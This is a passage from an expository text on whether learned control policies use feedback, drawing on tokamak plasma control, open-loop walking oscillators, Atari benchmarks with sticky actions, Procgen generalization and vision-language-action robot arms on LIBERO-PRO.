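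These controllers generalize even though they contain only tables, wiring and counting. A single table with a row for every combination of threshold levels across the humanoid's 376 sensor readings would need around 10^679 rows, while the two layers of small tables hold about 16 kilobytes of entries. Each small table lists all 64 of its possible inputs, but the controller as a whole also responds to combinations of readings that never occurred in training and that nobody listed. Whether a policy covers new situations therefore depends on how the computation is divided among its parts, not on whether it is called a table or a network.

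A controller's format affects how much memory it takes up, how fast it runs, how easily an engineer can check it, and what it does between the states its makers considered. In collision avoidance, that last difference prevented some near-collisions and perhaps caused others. But a table and a network that compute the same function give the same action for every observation, so if one closes the loop and corrects disturbances on a given plant, the other does too.

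An online predictive controller works out its action at each step, while the table and the frozen network both apply a law worked out beforehand. This difference remains even when they copy the controller's law exactly. Suppose the actuator in the one-number plant weakened and could push with a force of only 1. Once somebody entered the new limit, the online controller would plan around it from the next step onward. The three-row table and the two-neuron network would continue to output pushes of 2 until somebody worked out the law again.

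## Fusion plasma and simulated walking: tasks that do and do not need feedback

A recording can match a feedback law in an undisturbed run, so success is stronger evidence of feedback on some tasks than on others. No recording can hold a tall, narrow fusion plasma in place for long, because the plasma magnifies every small error. A simulated robot can walk fairly well using leg movements planned before its first step.

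### A network that shapes plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control the plasma in TCV, a Swiss research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 meters high and about half a meter wide.

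Tokamak controllers usually have several layers. Engineers calculate a schedule of coil currents and voltages in advance, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and electric current. Most machines also have an outer loop for the plasma's shape. In the TCV experiments, a conventional controller formed the plasma, then a single network took over all 19 control coils.

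Every 0.1 milliseconds, the network receives readings from 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 probes that measure the local magnetic field, and sensors for the currents in the 19 coils. It uses these readings and the present targets for the plasma to calculate 19 voltages. The control computer has only 50 microseconds for each calculation, so the network is small, with about 266,000 parameters. It is a feedforward network, meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier steps. This is unrelated to feedforward control. On the machine, the same inputs always produce the same voltages.

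Degrave and colleagues trained a separate policy for each experiment by reinforcement learning in a simulator, usually running 5,000 copies of the simulator at once for one to three days. A second, larger network, used only in training, estimated how much future reward each action would bring. The researchers varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution between simulated runs but never gave these values to the policy, so a single fixed policy had to work across the whole range. They also simulated sensor noise and delays. They then ran each policy on the real machine without adjusting its weights after training.

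For the first experiment, the researchers considered errors of up to 2 cm in the plasma's shape and 5 kiloamperes in its current reasonable. The average (root-mean-square) errors were smaller than that in all of these experiments:

| Experiment | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| Series of basic maneuvers | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Plasma 1.9 times as tall as wide | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
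| Reversed D shape | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads out the exhaust | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

The heated experiment is informative because the network had no sensor for the heating and could respond only to the magnetic effects. In another experiment, a network kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

Some quantities settled slightly off target, as the one-number plant did under a constant disturbance. Degrave and colleagues suggest a recurrent network might remove such errors, but warn that it might also fit the simulator too closely.

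### Why a recording cannot hold the plasma

Stretching a plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes its position unstable. The coils that stretch it pull from above and below, and the pulls balance at the midpoint. If the plasma drifts upward from there, the upper pull gets stronger and the lower one weaker, so the plasma drifts faster. If nothing corrects the drift, the plasma strikes the vessel and rapidly loses its pressure and current (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Roles of non-axisymmetric perturbations in free drift vertical displacement events on EAST*).

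When the plasma moves, it induces currents in the metal walls around it that resist the movement. These currents die away, so the walls slow the drift but don't stop it. *Non-linear Simulations of MHD Instabilities in Tokamaks Including Eddy Current Effects* (2014) describes the displacement as growing roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on the shape and conductivity of the surrounding metal.

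A small change to the one-number plant captures this:

x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t

The state x is now the plasma's distance from the target height, and it grows by 10% per step if the controller does nothing. An uncorrected error of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps, or five milliseconds at TCV's control rate. The most unstable plasma in the TCV experiments had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz. If that means an exponential rate of 1,400 per second, an error grows by about 15% per control step, so the model's 10% is slightly too low.

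It might seem that a sufficiently clever recording could still work. Suppose an engineer stores actions g(t) that would carry the plant along a planned path p_t, so that p_{t+1} = 1.1p_t + g(t). The real state differs from the plan by some error e_t, and disturbances d_t arrive along the way. Subtracting the planned path from the real one gives

e_{t+1} = 1.1e_t + d_t

The recorded actions cancel out of the equation for the error. A different recording changes the planned path, but the error still grows by 10% per step.

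A feedback controller can add a correction of -k times the error, where k is the gain. The error then follows

e_{t+1} = (1.1 - k)e_t + d_t

Without further disturbances, the error shrinks if 1.1 - k is between -1 and 1, that is, if k is between 0.1 and 2.1. A gain of 0.6 halves the error at every step. A gain of 0.05 is too weak, so the error still grows by 5% per step. A gain of 2.5 overcorrects, so the error changes sign and grows by 40% at every step.

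Knowing the disturbances better helps a recording little. If the engineer could predict the plant's path to within a millionth, the remaining error would still reach 1 after about 145 steps. For the error to stay below 1 for 500 steps, a twentieth of a second at TCV, it would have to start below 2 × 10^-21, with no later disturbances.

The figures for a real plasma are just as extreme. In the first TCV experiment, the growth rate reached 150 Hz, and one phase of the run lasted a quarter of a second. If it stayed near that rate throughout the phase, an uncorrected error would have grown by a factor of about 2 × 10^16. A plasma driven by a recording of the control commands would have had to start within a thousandth of a proton's width of the planned path to finish within a centimeter of the target.

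In practice, the disturbances are hard to predict. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024) lists small imbalances between coils, sensor noise, bursts at the plasma's edge and rapid shifts of current as possible causes of a vertical displacement. It treats the size of the initial displacement as one of the largest uncertainties in its predictions.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report what amounts to a direct test of a recording, in a simulation resembling the British tokamak MAST Upgrade. The coils follow a precomputed voltage schedule, to which a controller can add corrections every half millisecond. The team ran 15 episodes of 100 steps each, first with the schedule alone and then with two feedback controllers:

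| Controller | Steps survived, out of 1,500 | Episodes completed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule alone | 1,039 | 4 |
| Feedback modeled on MAST Upgrade's own controller | 1,222 | 11 |
| Feedback controller found by the team's automated search | 1,264 | 10 |

The schedule lasted longer than one might expect when vertical errors in most of these scenarios double about every 1.5 milliseconds, perhaps because a simulated plasma can start almost exactly in balance. The episodes were also only 50 milliseconds long. The comparison favors feedback in one respect, because the simulator gave both feedback controllers the true values of the quantities they were correcting rather than noisy measurements.

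Feedback is necessary for an unstable plant, but it isn't always sufficient. Suppose the actuator in the one-number model cannot push harder than 0.1. Once the state passes 1, even a full push at every step cannot bring it back. For example, a state of 1.2 grows to 1.22 after one step. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) describes a similar limit for plasmas like those planned for ARC, a proposed fusion power plant. In one case the growth rate was 11.2 per second, too fast for coils outside the vessel to counteract with 500 volts, and the plasma moved by over 8% of its minor radius within 0.8 seconds.

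The argument also applies only while the plasma is unstable. In one experiment, Degrave and colleagues rewarded a network only for maintaining the plasma's position and current. The trained network made the plasma less elongated, which removed the vertical instability. Holding that plasma at the right height is much weaker evidence of feedback than holding one that is 1.9 times as tall as it is wide.

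### Learned plasma control since 2025

Researchers have since put learned controllers on other tokamaks. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used a network to set 18 shaping coils on the American tokamak DIII-D 4,000 times per second. DIII-D also has a separate vertical stabilizer that runs at 20,000 steps per second. The researchers left it on at first, so a steady plasma did not show that the network could stabilize the plasma alone. In a longer test, they switched the stabilizer off after three seconds, and the quality of control did not change for the rest of the run.

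The DIII-D experiments also show that a fixed policy's training limits which disturbances it can handle. One early controller trained on a reference plasma heated only in short 2-megawatt bursts. It still controlled a plasma heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared when the heating stopped. For a later set of controllers, Subbotin and colleagues changed how the simulator treated plasma pressure. With these controllers, neither changing the heating nor injecting fuel pellets visibly moved the plasma's center.

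Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a network to control only the plasma's vertical position. On this Chinese machine, 95 of 251 recent runs had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement accounted for 77% of those. The network takes the plasma's vertical displacement as input and sets one voltage between -180 and 180 volts. At each training step, it was rewarded by the amount the displacement shrank.

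With its weights frozen, the network kept the plasma stable during its assigned control periods in more than ten runs. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds under the network with the preceding 100 milliseconds under the machine's usual proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Average errors were typically 1 to 5 millimeters under both controllers, and the network used less voltage in all seven runs. Conditions may have changed slightly from one period to the next.

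In one run, the plasma current began to ramp down while the network was still controlling the plasma. The plasma drifted away from the target and its oscillations grew. The network still responded to the displacement, but its fixed responses suited the changed plant less well. Xing and colleagues suggest either a more robust policy or one that adapts to the plant. In a simulation of a different run from the one used for training, adding integral action to the network cut a time-weighted measure of the error by 78%.

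*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (October 2026) cites further work from this year on EXL-50U and on EAST, another Chinese tokamak. Reinforcement learning does not always produce feedback controllers, though. Degrave and colleagues mention a project that used it to compute feedforward signals for plasma pressure and then ran them on the Korean tokamak KSTAR.

### Walking on a schedule

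Balance seems like an obvious job for feedback, since people who lose their balance have to notice and correct it. But Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found that fixed rhythms were enough to move several simulated robots forward. Their controller gives each joint i a desired angle at time t:

q_i^des(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

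The joint swings around a central angle b_i, by up to a_i in either direction. The phase θ_i tracks how far the joint is through its cycle, and the shift φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is not, so the leg can, for example, swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds.

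The equation includes no observations. Raffin and colleagues point out that one could compute all the desired angles in advance, so the oscillators amount to a recorded action sequence generated by a formula. They chose the constants with an optimization program that tried many combinations and favored those with higher total rewards, so the rewards affected the design of the rhythm but not its execution.

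They compared the oscillators with networks trained by two common reinforcement learning methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The tasks were five standard ones from the MuJoCo simulator, where the goal is mostly to move forward. These are the average rewards:

| Simulated robot | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
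| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

With the same amount of training, the oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks and SAC only on Swimmer. The PPO comparisons on Hopper and Walker2d are less certain, because the published PPO results for those two tasks are identical, including the error estimates, which may be a copying mistake. The oscillators needed only about a dozen constants, thousands of times fewer than the number of parameters in SAC's networks.

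A recording can work when errors in the plant shrink on their own. If the multiplier in the one-number model were 0.9 instead of 1.1, an error of 0.01 would shrink to about 0.00005 in 50 steps without correction. A body moving to a steady rhythm may behave similarly if its springs, weight and contact with the ground pull it back into step. Raffin and colleagues suggest that their oscillators exploit a robot's natural dynamics, although they had not expected the oscillators to work so well on Hopper and Walker2d, which have to balance.

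In one set of robustness tests, they added noise to the first sensor reading, replaced it with zero, or fixed it at five. SAC's performance fell rapidly, and PPO's fell less. The oscillators performed exactly as before because they do not use the sensor. A version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor did much better, apparently because it had learned to ignore the reading. The ordinary SAC network's actions depended on the sensor, but this dependence did not help it walk.

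Raffin and colleagues also applied pushes of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per episode. This was the only test that reduced the oscillators' performance. Because the oscillators don't use sensors, a broken sensor cannot harm them, but they also cannot detect a push.

The researchers then took the oscillators and SAC to a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. They trained both in simulation and measured the mean forward speed in simulation and on the robot:

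| Controller | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in simulation but not on the real machine. The oscillators' smooth rhythm gave the fastest walk yet recorded for this robot. But the result is a weak argument against feedback in general, because the simulator left out the dynamics of the motors and the researchers deliberately did not vary its conditions during training. Degrave and colleagues had varied the conditions in their plasma simulations, and SAC might have transferred better with that kind of training.

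### Where the controller ends

The oscillators do not drive the motors directly. They supply desired joint angles, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns these into torques, or turning forces. For each joint the torque is

τ = k_p(q^des - q) - k_d·v

where q is the measured angle, v is the measured speed of rotation, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The first term pushes the joint toward the desired angle, and the second damps its movement. This inner controller is closed-loop, because a push on the joint changes the measured angle, which changes the torque.

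Whether the robot walks open-loop therefore depends on what counts as the controller. The oscillators alone are open-loop and output desired angles, but a controller that also includes the PD controller outputs torques and uses feedback. Raffin and colleagues treat the PD controller as part of the environment because real robots usually accept position commands. They noticed that the torques looked periodic and suggested that more oscillators might be able to replace the PD controller, but did not test this.

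The choice also affects the comparison with the networks. The standard MuJoCo tasks take torques as actions, so a network that outputs torques directly has no ready-made inner loop. The comparison was more even on the quadruped because both SAC and the oscillators output desired joint angles.

The same ambiguity can arise even with an unstable plant. Take x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t again, and add an inner controller that follows a reference r_t:

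u_t = -0.6(x_t - r_t)

Substituting this into the plant's equation gives

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.6r_t

If r_t counts as the action, the plant includes the inner controller and its errors halve at every step, so a recorded list of references can steer it. For example, keeping r at 5/6 brings x to 1 and holds it there. If u_t counts as the action, the controller is closed-loop. The equipment is the same in both descriptions, and the unstable part still needs feedback, whether that feedback is counted as part of the plant or the controller.

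The TCV controller has a similar structure. Degrave and colleagues stored the network alongside a table of targets for each moment of the experiment. The table works like the oscillators, since it changes with time regardless of what the plasma does, while the network does the job of the inner controller. Calling the table an open-loop controller of a plasma that already has feedback would leave out the network, which holds the plasma up.

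The answer also depends on the quantity in question. The quadruped's PD controller corrects the angle of a knee, but nothing in the robot corrects its heading if somebody turns it around. Even the SAC network, which was rewarded for moving forward, observed only the angles and speeds of the joints, so it used feedback about them without directly measuring its forward speed.

### When success is evidence of feedback

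Success at TCV is strong evidence of feedback because replaying recorded commands could not have held the elongated plasmas for so long. This inference holds only if the plant is unstable, the disturbances are real and errors have enough time to grow. Crediting the network also requires ruling out that another controller was responsible, as the DIII-D team did by switching off the stabilizer.

Success in a simulator can be much weaker evidence, even with an unstable plant. If the simulator is deterministic, replaying a network's recorded actions from the same starting state will reproduce the run exactly, because no new errors appear. The same problem arises with recorded play in video games.

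High scores do not show that walking needs feedback either. SAC earned more than four times as much reward as the oscillators on HalfCheetah with the same amount of training, but a more complicated recording might have closed some of that gap. A disturbance test is more informative. If the robot recovers from a push under the live network but not under a replay of the network's saved actions, the recovery depended on feedback.

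## Atari games: recorded action sequences and networks that react

A program can score well at some Atari games without looking at the screen, even though they seem to demand quick reactions. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard testbed for reinforcement learning, runs dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness and that the testbed's emulator started each game in the same state, so the same joystick inputs always produced the same game. An enemy's movements followed from the starting state and the player's actions, even if they might look unpredictable to a human player. Repeating the recorded inputs from a good game would therefore reproduce it exactly.

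### The Brute

Some of the researchers had already built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions and keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each node in the tree stands for a history, meaning the full list of actions and observations since the game began. The Brute repeats four steps:

1. Start a new game at the root of the tree and, at each node, take the action with the highest value found so far.
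2. Occasionally take a random action instead. The chance of this is below 1% in the published settings and falls as visits to a node increase.
3. When the game ends, add any new histories to the tree.
4. Work back from the end of the game to the beginning, updating the value of each action taken.

The update is the formula behind the collision-avoidance table without the probabilities, because in a deterministic game each action has only one result:

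Q(h, a) = r + max Q(h', a')

Here r is the number of points earned, and the histories h and h' replace the states s and s'. Untried actions are given a value of minus infinity. The value of an action is therefore the most points that any game so far has earned from that action onward. One try is enough to measure it, because a second try would give the same result.

In a game that lasts two moves, the Brute might go left twice and score 10, so both of those actions get the value 10. In the next game it goes left, then randomly goes right and scores 30. The value of going left at the start rises to 30, and the Brute now plays left then right until another random action leads to a higher score.

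With 18 joystick actions and up to 3,600 decisions in five minutes of play, a real game has more than 10^4500 possible sequences, far too many to search fully. The Brute instead explores sequences close to the best one it has found so far, which works because single actions rarely matter much in most Atari games. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

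### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, a small change to the testbed meant to expose such recordings. At each frame, independently of the others, the emulator has some probability, usually 0.25, of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. A new action therefore arrives a third of a frame late on average, or about 6 milliseconds. A player who watches the screen can easily make up for this delay, but a recording in which the action changes 100 times has only about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of playing back exactly as stored.

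They compared the Brute with two methods that learn from the screen. Sarsa is an older method that here used hand-designed descriptions of the image, and a deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the future score each action would bring. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
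| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the best score on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN lost at most 11% and Sarsa at most 19%.

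The researchers trained and scored all three methods with sticky actions, and scored them while they were still learning, so this was not quite a test of how finished policies handle disturbances. The results show that DQN can learn to play despite the randomness, but not that a network trained on the deterministic game would keep its score if sticky actions were added afterward.

An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, suggests that a neural network can depend on determinism too. It compared two versions of a network-based player on 61 games. The version trained with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games, but the other version did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness.

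The Brute's histories include observations as well as actions. In a deterministic game the observations add nothing, because the actions already determine them. With sticky actions, the same inputs can lead to different screens, and the tree branches accordingly. In principle the Brute's next action then depends on what it observes, unlike the next action in a recording. But two games rarely share the same history for long, so the Brute soon reaches a history that isn't in its tree. It works as an exact-match table whose rows are whole histories, and it fails the way the table for the one-number plant failed at 5.2.

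Randomizing only the start of the game is a weaker check. Some researchers had the player do nothing for a random number of frames at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, since the game is deterministic from then on. A program could store one recording for each possible delay and use the first screen after the delay to choose the right one.

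### Go-Explore: from recordings to a policy

Recordings can also be useful for training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, later published in *Nature*) introduced Go-Explore, a method for games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to get through long stretches of a dangerous maze before earning any points, and a beginner acting at random almost never gets that far.

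The main version of Go-Explore begins by building an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grayscale image and treats similar images as the same place. Then it repeatedly picks a place from the archive, restores the emulator to the state saved for that place, takes up to 100 random actions, and stores any new places along with the actions that led there. If it finds a better route to a known place, it replaces the old one. This produces recorded action sequences, some with very high scores, that work only because the emulator is deterministic.

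The second stage, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, trains a neural network from these recordings with sticky actions switched on. It uses a modified form of the "backward algorithm", which starts the player near the end of a recording and moves the starting point earlier as the player learns to match the recorded score. Sticky actions keep moving the player slightly off the recorded route, so the network must also learn what to do on nearby screens that the recording doesn't cover.

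The researchers tested promising versions of each network over 100 games, then retested the best one over 1,000 new games so that a lucky run would not inflate the result. All the tests used sticky actions. These are six of the eleven games:

| Game | Best recording, no randomness | Trained network, sticky actions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
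| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The networks matched or beat the recordings on eight of the eleven games, even though the recordings had the easier conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues say this is because the second stage is better at picking up small gains in score and because each network trained on recordings from ten separate searches rather than one. In an earlier paper on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), robustification on Montezuma's Revenge failed with one recording and succeeded with ten.

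In another version, the researchers gave the search extra information, such as the player's room and position. The resulting networks averaged 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. When the researchers removed the usual time limit, one network often passed 40 million points, after the equivalent of about 58 hours of continuous play. A recorded action sequence could not plausibly last that long with sticky actions. The network had trained on the same game, so its success is much better evidence that it reacts than that it could handle an unfamiliar game.

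### How many levels a network needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The researchers trained networks on different numbers of levels, for the same number of steps each time, and then tested them with their weights frozen on new levels from the same generator.

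They tried a small network of a kind common in Atari research and a deeper one that borrows its design from IMPALA, a large-scale training system. The table gives the percentage of levels solved. The gap is the difference between training levels and new levels, calculated before rounding:

| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Gap | Small network's gap |
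|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | -0.2 | 0.8 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had practiced on and about two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed roughly 4,000 levels to bring the gap between practiced and new levels below two percentage points, and the small one needed 16,000. Closing the gap took even more training in random mazes. Networks with memory solved 99.2% of their 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not disappear until they trained on 128,000 mazes.

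A year later, the same group extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. The networks overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels.

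In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order, as is usual in Atari games. A network started every game on level one and advanced only after finishing the current level. In most games, the networks became competent at the first several levels. Their performance fell sharply when other levels were mixed in at random, and the researchers concluded that the networks had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

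### Reacting without generalizing

The networks in that experiment had no memory and no clock, so they could not have played back a recorded sequence of actions by time. Each action depended on the current screen. Their training method, PPO, also chooses actions partly at random, so they had to handle slightly different screens from one attempt to the next. They could still memorize which action went with which familiar-looking screen, much like a nearest-entry table whose entries all lie near a few known routes.

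A network can pass a disturbance test on a level it knows. If a sticky action makes it jump late, it can adjust because the next screen is different. On a new level, the same network may run straight into an obstacle because a different action was right on the most similar screens in its training. This is why Cobbe and colleagues say that sticky actions address overfitting only superficially. However, when they trained networks on 500 levels of CoinRun, they found that occasional random actions during training improved results on new levels more than any other single remedy they tried.

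The rules of Procgen's games are deterministic, and its standard maze is visible all at once. A program could therefore work out the route through any new maze from the first picture, then play all the moves open-loop, without looking again. It would solve mazes that nobody had listed, but one sticky action at a corner would make it miss a turn, and every later move would start from the wrong place. Solving new levels is thus evidence of generalization but not necessarily of error correction, just as the oscillators' walking in the MuJoCo simulator was not evidence that they sensed a stumble.

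### What newer work has found

The CoinRun and Procgen results are seven or eight years old and come from small networks trained from scratch. More recent tests of networks trained this way still show the same separation.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari games by overwriting values in the emulator's memory, mostly making the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one change stops all the cars. The agents had trained on the original games with sticky actions, meaning that the emulator repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step, so they probably didn't earn their scores by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. Yet every type of agent scored much worse overall on the changed games. Among agents that learned directly from the screen, those trained with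 IMPALA lost the least, but they still lost more than half their score on 10 of 15 games chosen for a comparison with people.

In Pong, an agent can react to the wrong thing. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and earlier work had found that trained agents relied on the paddle. Blüml and colleagues made a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the game no harder for somebody watching the ball, but it removes the cue the agents use. The agents' actions still depend on the screen, but the agents no longer hit the ball reliably.

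More than 120 volunteers also played the games, and on average they improved on 13 of the 15 changed versions. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they always played the changed version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and, unlike the trained agents, could keep learning while they played it. But the humans' practice cannot explain why the agents got worse at easier games.

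*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, September 2026) compared networks' scores with the score from pressing buttons at random, which most earlier studies had not done. In five of eight Procgen games, networks trained on 200 levels clearly beat random play on new levels. In the current version of CoinRun, a coin is worth 10 points and random play averages 3.28, so random play reaches the coin about a third of the time. A network that reaches the coin on two thirds of new levels therefore succeeds only about twice as often as random play.

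The study also compared two ways of choosing actions with the same frozen weights. A network of this kind outputs a probability for each action. The player can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Average scores on new levels were:

| Game | Random play | Drawn from the probabilities | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
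| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | -2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same weights score five times as much as random play under one rule for choosing actions, and about half as much as random play under the other. Frozen weights therefore determine the policy only in combination with that rule. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action may make the player keep repeating a failed route, which random choices would eventually interrupt, but did not isolate the cause. A network with no memory and a deterministic rule will repeat the same loop forever if the game returns to exactly the same state.

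Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a gem, is the clearest case of learning that did not carry over to new levels. Training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million raised the average score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve the score on new levels. These were short training runs with few repetitions, so longer training or more levels might close the gap, as more levels did in CoinRun.

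## Robot arms that reach for objects that are not there

Robot arms can fail in a similar way to the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In 2025, researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated table and told a robot arm to pick it up. The arm reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper there.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

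The network driving the arm was a vision-language-action model, or VLA. As Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output robot actions, mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Leaving randomness aside, the resulting policy has the form

A_t = π(I_t, l_t, q_t)

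where I_t stands for the camera images at step t, l_t for the written instruction, q_t for the measured pose of the robot, and A_t for the next several actions. The weights stay frozen during the tests described here.

Developers of these models report results on the LIBERO benchmark more often than on any other. It has four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, each with ten simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models now succeed in well over 90% of attempts. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for the objects' starting positions, which differ by amounts too small to see. A model could therefore score nearly 100% by always reaching for the same place.

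### What LIBERO-PRO changed

Zhou and colleagues built a version of the benchmark with larger changes. They altered the color, texture or size of the objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, set a different task, or changed the background and lighting. Each task was still possible. They tested the open-source model OpenVLA, and pi0 and pi0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, with 50 episodes per task.

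The three models had a reported success rate above 90% on the original tasks, although other studies report an average of about 77% for OpenVLA. Moving the objects or changing the task reduced success to nearly zero. The main exception was pi0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

Zhou and colleagues also moved an object gradually away from its usual place. OpenVLA and pi0 failed once it was more than about 0.2 units away, and pi0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit, but meters would fit later measurements by other researchers.

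The arm grasped at empty air when the researchers removed the salad dressing, and it picked up a can of alphabet soup when they put one where the dressing had been.

The findings about language are harder to reconcile. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" or random letters left the arm's path nearly unchanged, which suggests that the words hardly matter. Yet Zhou and colleagues also report that the models are severely sensitive to slight paraphrases. The nonsense test is an illustration with one task rather than a full set of scores, so the two findings may come from different models or suites. Another possibility is that the scene determines the movement when the instruction is meaningless, while a paraphrase sends the arm toward a place that training associated with similar words.

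### Playback, or feedback about the wrong thing

Kadam and Parsa note that most vision-language-action models receive only the current images, instruction and pose. Like the networks that memorized Procgen levels, these models therefore have no clock or memory that would let them replay actions by time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized action sequences and layouts, but if they mean replay by time, this can't be right for most of them.

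What such a model could have memorized is a path, in the form of a next movement for each position of the arm. This would be feedback about the arm but not about the object. The one-number plant shows the difference. Let x be the position of a hand on a line, starting at 0, and let the object stand at w, which was always 8 in training. Three policies produce identical training runs:

- a recording of the movements 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on
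- feedback toward the remembered place, u = -0.5(x - 8)
- feedback toward the object, u = -0.5(x - w)

Two tests separate them:

| Policy | Final position if the object moves to 12 | Final position if the object stays at 8 and something pushes the hand back by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 8 | 5 |
| Feedback toward the remembered place | 8 | 8 |
| Feedback toward the object | 12 | 8 |

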